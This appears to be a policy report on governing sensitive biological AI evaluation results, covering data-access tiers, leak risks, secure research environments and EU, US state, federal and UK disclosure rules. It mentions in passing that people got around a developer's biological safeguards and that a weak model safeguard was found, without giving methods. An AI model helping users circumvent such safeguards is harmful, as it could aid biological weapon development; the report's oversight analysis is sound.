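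Some developers already manage access. Biohub, a research organisation with its own biological AI platform, reviews requests to work with restricted keywords or sequences. Its *Request for Research Access* says approval may take up to 30 days. Such controls are unusual, and NTI's *Risky Business* reports that most people can use powerful biological AI models without encountering anything like a guardrail.

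### Biosecurity Data Levels

Another proposal would restrict the data developers use to train these models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4. The names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are unrelated.

BDL-0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. BDL-1 covers data from which a model could learn the general patterns of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. BDL-2 covers the properties of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, and BDL-3 the properties of those likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread. BDL-4 covers data about changes that make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its natural form. The restrictions would apply only to new data, because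 nobody can withdraw what is already online.

A shorter version of the proposal, published in *Science* as *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, calls on governments, research funders and other organisations to impose the restrictions. More than 100 researchers had endorsed an earlier, more general appeal to prevent harmful uses of AI, which included a call for controls on data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that they had endorsed the framework itself. The five levels are a later attempt to work out the details, so they have less support than the article implied.

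The evidence for restricting data comes from models trained without data on certain viruses. These models did worse on tasks involving those viruses, and one improved when researchers put such data back. Moritz Hanke, a co-author, told Euronews (2026) that limits on data might be one of the most promising ways to reduce risk now that developers around the world release open-weight models. If the most dangerous data is hard to get, it matters less that anyone can download and retrain a model.

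Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness in this argument. They assume that a model can't acquire a dangerous ability without closely related data, in particular laboratory measurements of what a virus does. Yet several existing models use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viruses will thrive. If future models can infer the rest of what a virus does from plentiful, unrestricted data, restricting access to the laboratory measurements would achieve little, and the levels would need revision.

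The restrictions could also slow the response to an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this question about the first weeks of that pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. This would help once everyone agreed that an outbreak was significant, but scientists also need data in the days before that, when they are trying to find out whether it is. A government that adopted the levels should decide in advance who can lift them and how quickly.

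The levels would cover some of the most dangerous results of AI testing and miss others. If a team made AI-designed viruses in a laboratory and recorded which ones worked, its records could easily belong in BDL-4. An answer key or a transcript might be more useful to a novice than those records, but it would fall outside the system because it is not data about a pathogen.

### Can managed access prevent leaks?

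Every approved user could leak the material, through carelessness, theft or malice. Suppose each has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 10% with 10 users and about 39% with 50. The true figures are unknown, but the risk grows with the number of users, while the scientific benefit of adding another probably shrinks.

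A non-disclosure agreement discourages deliberate leaks, but it cannot undo one. Bloomfield and colleagues describe several technical measures that could help. Hidden marks in a dataset can identify the source of a leaked copy, but it is hard to make the marks survive editing, and an enemy might plant them to frame someone else. Logs record who opened a file and when. Software can flag a sudden surge in downloads, but nobody yet knows enough about normal behaviour to avoid many false alarms.

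The most promising option is a trusted research environment, a secure computer system in which scientists analyse data without taking it away. They run their own code inside the system, and staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY, for example, lets researchers study health records in England this way. An evaluator could put the transcripts of an uplift study into a similar system, and other teams could look for bad advice or test a different explanation of the results without receiving a copy.

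Keeping the files in one place protects a huge dataset or an AI model, because nobody can memorise either. It protects transcripts less well, since a reader may need to remember only one good piece of advice. For the most sensitive transcripts, outside researchers could submit their questions to the original team, with an independent observer checking that the team answers honestly.

### Whom does it exclude?

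Carter and Butchello warn that legitimacy checks tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A capable scientist at a young institute, with few publications and a free email account, could struggle to pass several of the suggested checks. Some experts they interviewed wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person, not an automated system, to make the decision. Flexibility makes the process fairer but less predictable, because two reviewers may judge the same explanation differently.

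Company access schemes can be even narrower. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can hinder some researchers with beneficial aims, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives approved customers a less restricted version of its services. But only customers at select institutions with OpenAI service agreements are eligible, so an independent scientist who wanted to check the company's claims about biological risk would apparently not qualify.

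Malicious applicants are probably so rare that almost everyone a committee refused would be innocent. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, another of the Paraphrase Project's authors, told WBHM that his company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is malicious, and the committee refuses 90% of malicious applicants and 5% of legitimate ones. For every 1,000 applications, it would refuse about 50 legitimate scientists and, on average, 0.9 malicious people, so about 98% of its refusals would be mistakes.

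Those mistakes may still be worth accepting if the one malicious person could do enormous harm. But they are a strong reason to explain each refusal and allow an appeal, as IBBIS does. Evaluators should probably also restrict as little material as possible, because each item they add will mostly inconvenience honest people. The checks will also miss some malicious people, such as an insider at a famous university, who would pass nearly all of them.

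### Who can afford it?

Microsoft had money for an endowment, in-house security experts and time. Few university teams have any of these. Wittmann estimated that deciding what to release and how took a year and a half to two years, and he hoped other teams could go faster by following the example. Alexanian said IBBIS was already discussing similar arrangements with other people who hold sensitive results.

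Many of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed believed a simple registration process could reduce risks without burdening users much. Carter and Butchello add that developers with few resources or high staff turnover could struggle to maintain one. Stricter checks would need extra staff and continuing support. Developers also have no standard licence they could adopt. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to pay for shared platforms and to offer cheap computing to developers who manage access properly.

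Shared platforms make even more sense for evaluators. Once the people who built a benchmark move to other jobs, there may be nobody left to answer requests for its questions, which then stay restricted indefinitely. A single platform could handle requests for dozens of benchmarks with one trained committee, and approved scientists wouldn't have to prove their identity each time. It would also attract thieves, so it should store the most dangerous material separately or leave it with its owners.

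### What if nothing can fix the problem?

Microsoft's team could delay publication until a fix existed because a few organisations could provide one. Similarly, OpenAI could repair the weak safeguard that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra.

Other findings have no such fix. If an evaluator discovers that an open-weight model gives novices reliable help with demanding laboratory work, the developer can improve the next version, but people will keep their copies of the old one. Even the Paraphrase Project's fix was only partial, since the updated software still missed a small fraction of the designs. In a comment for journalists published by the Science Media Centre, an expert pointed to a harder problem. The software looks for known proteins of concern, but in future it may have to recognise harmful ones that nobody has seen before.

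An evaluator who promises to publish once there is a fix may end up keeping the finding secret forever if no fix comes. Security researchers often avoid this by setting a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish whether or not the company has acted. This puts pressure on a slow company, but in biology, publishing the details at the deadline could harm the public. A better rule would set a deadline for announcing that a serious weakness exists and who is responsible for it, while keeping the details restricted.

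*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recommends disclosing hazardous information in the way that most disadvantages malicious people. When nobody can fix the problem, this could mean giving each recipient only the part they can use. In the open-weight example, evaluators could tell other developers what kind of training data to leave out, DNA manufacturers which kinds of orders to check more closely, and health agencies what kind of outbreak to prepare for. Only a few independent reviewers would need the transcripts, to confirm that the finding was correct.

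When the committee reviews the restrictions on such findings, it should be able to tighten them as well as relax them. IBBIS plans to declassify material when the risks subside, but the risk from an unfixable finding could grow as equipment becomes cheaper and AI systems improve. The committee could stop approving new users and require existing ones to delete their files, although it couldn't be sure that they had.

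### A group that shares only public information

NTI takes a very different approach in the working group on evaluation practice that it convenes with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing. Members may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and only at a high level. They come from organisations in China, the European Union, the UK and the US that develop or run biological tests of AI.

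Members may not share exact prompts, ways around safeguards, weaknesses in particular models, unpublished test questions or laboratory advice. Removing names from confidential material does not make it acceptable to share. NTI invites the members and does not publish a list of them. Discussions follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

These rules suit a group whose members come from rival countries and companies. IBBIS can share sensitive files because it checks each recipient and has them sign an agreement, but no single body could vouch for evaluators in both Beijing and Washington to both governments' satisfaction. Limiting members to public information also helps them avoid most export controls and gives cautious employers less reason to forbid them to attend.

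The group can still help make findings easier to compare. Evaluators in the four jurisdictions have developed their methods with little contact, and their findings about the same model can appear to conflict. The group plans to produce a common classification of tests, a shared template for reporting them and a list of research priorities. The template could help readers see whether two teams disagreed because one had tested a different version of the model or had given it more time to reason.

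The group's most interesting plan is an exercise in which all the members interpret the same published or hypothetical finding and say what they would do about safeguards and release. If they disagree, the group will try to find out why. They might read the evidence differently, imagine different attackers or have different thresholds for acting. Governments could learn a lot from this, because more tests will not settle a dispute about thresholds.

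The rules prevent members from resolving other disputes. If two teams used secret questions and got opposite results, neither could show the other its questions, so the group might never learn whether one answer key was wrong. Members could partly overcome this by agreeing on a general design and then working separately. Each team would write its own secret questions, test the same open-weight model and publish its score in the shared format. The group could discuss the scores freely because they would be public. NTI allows something close to this, since the group may outline studies for members to carry out independently.

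Not publishing the membership is harder to defend. It may protect people whose governments or employers dislike such contacts, but outsiders cannot tell whether the new template comes mostly from independent evaluators or from companies that will use it to describe their own products. NTI could publish the number of members from each country and each type of organisation without identifying anyone.

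The group also cannot handle emergencies. A Chinese evaluator who discovered a dangerous weakness in an American model could not mention it at a meeting, and would have to approach the developer or a government directly. An American evaluator with a similar finding about a Chinese model might first have to ask a lawyer whether the rule on entities of concern allowed the contact. The group could at least make contact easier by publishing a directory of the people who handle such reports at each company and government institute, since official contacts are not secret.

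## What must AI developers tell governments, and what may they keep from the public?

Developers that follow the EU's code of practice must give officials all their relevant test results, with almost no redactions, at about the time they release a powerful model. Laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers to publish summaries, and state officials see little more than the public does. The US federal government has no such law and gets early access to models through a framework that it has refused to describe. The UK tests models by agreement with companies and decides for itself what to publish.

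Lawmakers wrote all of these rules for AI risks in general, so the clauses that govern a biological test result often also cover cyberattacks and loss of control.

### Which developers must test for biological risk?

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models on the market. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that these providers must assess and mitigate biological risks. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can do so. A company may decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, but it must then satisfy the European Commission in some other way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*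 (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls start on August 2, 2026.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York and Illinois use the same limits. None of the three states prescribes a biological test. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it decides whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". Such risks include a model giving "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer chooses the tests and thresholds, and its main duty is to follow its own framework, so a developer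 that promises little can comply easily.

The definition also excludes risk from information that people can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a general AI model. Legislators had good reason to exclude cases where a chatbot repeats a textbook. But the exclusion could matter a great deal in biology, because much of the uplift that researchers measure comes from help with using public information, such as choosing a workable combination of materials and method. A developer could argue that the exclusion covers such help. The better argument is that advice tailored to one person's failed experiment is not available elsewhere in similar form, but the text doesn't settle the question.

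These laws may not cover biological AI models at all. ESM3, which designs proteins, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the states'. The Commission can designate a model below its threshold, but only if the model counts as general-purpose. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, find the Act ambiguous on whether ESM3 does. They would like the duties to apply, because the providers of ESM3 and similar models would then have to assess and reduce dual-use risks. The three states' laws exclude any model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, whatever it can do.

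### What do officials receive?

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU Code, requires each company that has signed the Code to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models. The report must contain all test results relevant to systemic risk. It must also explain how the company ran and scored each test, how it drew out the model's best performance, and how the scores compare with human baselines where these exist. For every relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five inputs and outputs, chosen at random so that it cannot send only the most reassuring examples, and the Office can ask for more.

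In a biological test, those samples could include the questions and answers that evaluators try hardest to protect. The Code lets the AI Office specify a secure channel for receiving them, but the Office must then guard sensitive material submitted by many of the leading developers. A leak from its files could therefore be worse than a leak from any one company.

A company can send the Model Report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith. The interim report must justify the release but need not include the test results, so people could be using a model for three weeks before officials see them.

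Signatories can redact a Model Report only where national security laws require it. This exception is narrow, but it could affect most of the leading developers because they are American. If the US government classified the results of a biological test it had run with a company, the company would have to withhold them from the AI Office.

The states require much less. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. State officials get no fuller version of these. They do privately receive a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its own models, normally every three months. This could be valuable because companies use new models internally before release and keep versions without safeguards for testing, though officials still see only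 a summary written by the company.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The definition covers actual harm and some kinds of deception by a model outside a test, so a worrying test result would not normally count. For example, a company that found its model tripled novices' success in the laboratory would have no incident to report. The Congressional Research Service notes that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had got around its biological safeguards. Anthropic described them as working scientists and did not say they intended harm. The state laws would probably not have required that disclosure.

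The EU Code handles new evidence better. A signatory must update its Model Report when something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include near misses and improved testing methods. The signatory must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

| | EU Code of Practice | California and New York | Illinois |
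|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess biological risk | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model above 10²⁶ operations, using their own frameworks | The same; framework duty starts in 2028 |
| Who receives the full results | The AI Office | Nobody outside the company | From 2028, an outside auditor, as far as the audit requires |
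| What the public sees | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Summaries of assessments and results | The same, plus a redacted audit report from 2028 |
| Grounds for removing material | Keeping safeguards and security effective; sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same |
| Who can check the removals | The AI Office, which has the full report | Nobody routinely | The auditor, except for removals from the audit report itself |

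### Who checks what a company leaves out?

Suppose a company gives novices a version of its model without safeguards and has them attempt a harmless laboratory exercise. Of these novices, 30% succeed, compared with 10% of a group that has only the internet. The public version refuses most of the relevant questions, so the company releases it. Under the EU Code, the AI Office would receive both percentages, the method and a random sample of the transcripts. In California, the company could publish a sentence saying that the model gave novices some extra help and that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Readers would not learn that the model tripled the success rate, how many people took part or how often the safeguards fail.

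If the company published a longer document and blacked out the 30%, California law would require it to describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as it could without defeating the redaction's purpose. It would also have to keep the original for five years. But the law requires only summaries, which always leave things out, so the company could plausibly claim that it had redacted nothing and did not have to explain the omission.

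All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that described a threefold increase as no meaningful help would probably break this rule. But the state would have to learn the real figure before it could enforce the rule, most likely from an employee. The Illinois law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation, to the authorities. Outside evaluators are not the developer's employees, so those who have signed non-disclosure agreements apparently get no such protection.

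New York's original RAISE Act would have let the state's attorney general read a company's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but legislators dropped that provision when they rewrote the bill to match California's. Although the protocol was a safety plan and not a set of test results, officials could have compared it with the public version to see what the company was removing.

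Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It differs slightly from California's law in requiring the framework to describe the company's methods "in detail", although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. A more important difference is that the new office administering New York's law can consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would make AI safer and more transparent (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The office could arguably use that power to require fuller biological results without another law.

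Illinois has gone further by requiring audits. From 2028, every large developer will have to hire an independent auditor once a year to check whether it follows its own framework. The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear mechanism yet for verifying this. The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

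The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read the material on company premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays for the audit, but it can't make the payment depend on the result.

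The auditor determines whether the company complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and reports, not whether a biological test measured anything useful. The auditor must have experience working with experts in the safety of advanced models, but the law doesn't require anyone on the audit to understand biology. A company could therefore pass its audit with a weak test, as long as it ran the test it had promised.

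An auditor can probably check the company's redactions, because the rule that redactions must be necessary is in the same section of the law. But the company also redacts the finished audit report before publishing it and sending it to the state. Officials who ask for the report are entitled only to a version "with redactions". The law exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, but no clause requires the company to provide one. Illinois could fix this with a short amendment letting officials read the full report at the company's offices.

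In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office can compare the full Model Report with the public summary, so it can see what a company removed. But the Code does not require the company to tell the public why, and it requires a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Office also has to protect confidential information, so it may know that a summary is unhelpful but be unable to explain how.

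### Results that officials can't compare

A regulator that receives every result may still struggle to interpret them together. GovAI found that companies' biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. One company might measure its model against virologists and another against novices with internet access. If both reported that their model "exceeds the human baseline", an official could not tell from those reports which model was more dangerous.

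GovAI identified two other problems. Companies have mostly tested the public versions of their models and pay less consistent attention to others, such as the less restricted versions available to approved scientists through trusted access programmes. Safeguard results for the public version reveal little about what an insider at an approved laboratory could do with a less restricted one. Officials also have limited information about how companies monitor new biological findings, decide who needs to know about them, and respond.

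GovAI made nine recommendations and prioritized five. Under those five, companies should evaluate the risks of trusted access and set up processes for monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release. They should report how well their safeguards work and how easily people can defeat them. They should also link each capability threshold to a named response and report uplift in a standard format.

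The standard format is probably the easiest to introduce, but like STREAM it would only make poor tests easier to recognise. Linking thresholds to specific responses could achieve more. If a company has committed in advance to restrict a model whenever novices' success doubles, officials can check whether it has done so. Without that commitment, the company can decide after seeing the result that doubling is acceptable.

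Some recommendations depend on the AI Office issuing guidance or revising the Code. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter suggested in July 2025 that the Commission review it about every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases. Guidance would be quicker, which matters because developers release new models every few months.

The Office also needs people who can understand the reports. The same chairs endorsed a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff, and warned that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier developments. For biology, the Office can draw on the expertise of the consortium that includes SecureBio, GovAI and Nemesys Insights. But the field is so small that the organisations advising the Office also recommend rules to it, and SecureBio tests models for the companies the Office regulates. The Office should publish its contractors'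 other clients and keep contractors away from reports on models they have tested.

### Federal testing without a statute

Congress has not passed a law giving the federal government broad authority over AI, so federal testing depends mainly on agreements with companies. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) conducts much of this testing. The department created CAISI in 2025 by reorganising the US AI Safety Institute, and asked it to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate risks to national security, including biosecurity.

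The US government has published biological results for named models before. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and the UK institute released joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The reports included scores on biological research tasks, as well as software and cybersecurity results. The biological scores were relatively safe to publish because they concerned general research skills.

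In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

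Early access could improve biological testing considerably. Thirty days is enough to run benchmarks and test a model's safeguards, and officials could ask for changes before the model's public release. A laboratory trial like Active Site's takes far longer than that, so the government would have to rely on faster tests.

In November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Unless companies tell them, outsiders can't know which models the government has tested, whether anyone tested them for biological risk, or what result would delay a release. Some details of the tests should stay secret, but a list of the models, the name of the responsible office and a general description of the process would not help someone planning an attack.

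The White House Accord on Super Intelligence might bring more outside scrutiny. Companies signed these voluntary commitments with President Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

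The companies must therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor hired for its knowledge of financial controls or cybersecurity may be a poor judge of a virology test. The standards should at least specify whether auditors will examine biological evaluations, whether they can see the underlying evidence and who will read their reports. Without these details, an audit could range from a close review of the transcripts to a check that the company has a safety team.

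The Accord could also affect the states. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance whose requirements are at least substantially equivalent to its own, and that companies can then follow those instead. A voluntary promise to hire an auditor probably wouldn't qualify, because the federal document has to require independent audits. But if the administration turned the Accord into binding standards that Illinois considered equivalent, those standards could replace the state's audits before the first one took place.

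### How the UK compares

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no regulation to enforce, as the EU Code's chairs have noted, and companies give it access to their models voluntarily. Its staff can question a model directly instead of reading a company's summary, as officials in California do. Its main advantage is that it designs and runs its own tests, including laboratory studies, so its knowledge of a model doesn't depend on what the company chose to measure.

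AISI's recent public reports disclose less about biology than the joint reports of 2024 did. They leave out the models' names and AISI's laboratory success rates. The findings have become more worrying since 2024, so some extra caution makes sense. But readers cannot tell from the reports whether a particular company fixed a weakness that AISI had found.

The voluntary arrangement could also discourage AISI from publishing findings that embarrass a company. No UK law obliges a developer to show AISI its own test results or to let AISI test its next model, so AISI might lose access if it published such findings. There is no evidence that this risk has influenced its biological reports, but readers would be unable to tell if it had.

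In the UK, people can request AISI's records under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials must weigh the public interest before withholding records on national security or commercial grounds, and an independent commissioner can review a refusal. Information that a company supplied in confidence has stronger protection. By contrast, California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments from public records laws entirely, so a journalist would have no right to even a harmless part of one.

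### What can secrecy protect, and what can it hide?

Confidential reporting lets officials read test transcripts that would be dangerous to publish. It may also make companies more candid. Companies that expect every bad result to become a headline have a reason to run fewer tests or describe them vaguely, but they can give the raw evidence to a regulator they trust. Officials can then do things that no single company can, such as comparing several models, combining the results with intelligence about people seeking weapons, or warning DNA manufacturers about a gap in their checks.

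These benefits depend on officials being able to recognise a weak test. Outside scientists often find problems that a study's own team missed, as Rodriguez and colleagues did in Active Site's trial, and a regulator with a few overworked staff could easily miss them too. If a company's test is too small to detect a real danger, and only the company and one official have read the report, the flaw may go unnoticed for years.

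Secrecy can also serve commercial interests. The three state laws let companies redact information to protect trade secrets or public safety, so a company, like a funder, can cite the risk of misuse to hide an embarrassing result.

Governments have their own reasons to keep a company's warning secret. An official who receives a warning and does nothing will face little criticism if the public never learns of it. The government may also be buying the company's models, or trying to help its AI industry compete with another country's. Even a conscientious official may put off a difficult decision when no one outside government is waiting for it.

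Public evaluation results can help prompt action. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that Scott Wisor of the nonprofit Secure AI told Illinois legislators considering SB 315 that three leading companies had reported in their own safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. The companies disclosed this conclusion without publishing any instructions. If they had told only a federal agency, state legislators would have had less evidence that the problem was real.

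Confidential reports should therefore add to public ones instead of replacing them. Even when the details must stay confidential, the public can safely know whether a result crossed a threshold and what the company did next.

### Cleared reviewers and better summaries

A government could let independent experts with security clearance read the full reports and publish their conclusions. Similarly, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism laws sees secret material and writes reports that the government must lay before Parliament. A reviewer of biological evaluations could tell the public that a company's test was too small, or that officials had ignored a warning, without revealing the transcripts.

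Unlike NSABB, such a reviewer would need the power to choose its own cases. The reviewer should also have a fixed term, so that officials could not remove them for an awkward report. They should be able to publish a general conclusion without the company's approval.

Finding suitable reviewers in such a small field would be hard. The EU Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, which could exclude an organisation that relied on that company's fees. Illinois is more permissive, since companies there pay their own auditors. New York and Illinois already plan to charge large developers to cover the cost of administering their laws. The states could also use these fees to pay reviewers, so that companies funded the reviews without choosing the reviewers.

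Reviewers would also need a practical way to re-analyse trials. The Illinois restrictions on notes and copies suit someone checking whether a company followed a procedure, but a reviewer can't re-analyse a trial from memory. A secure computer on the company's premises would let the reviewer run calculations without taking files away. A favourable review could still give false reassurance if people assumed it covered everything, so reviewers should state which tests and model versions they did and did not examine.

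States could improve public summaries sooner and at lower cost. Illinois already requires large developers to publish theirs in a machine-readable format, but this is of limited use while each company decides what to include. The states could require summaries to include the details that STREAM lists and the company's response to each result. They could also require companies to explain significant omissions, as they must already do for redactions.

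Regulators should also have to report on their own conduct. The 90-day deadline common in security research could apply to them, requiring them to announce that they had received a serious warning and describe their response in general terms. A regulator could omit the model's name if publishing it would create an attention hazard, provided a cleared reviewer confirmed that the omission was justified. It should still have to publish the date it received the warning, which is of no use to an attacker, so that legislators can ask what officials have done since.
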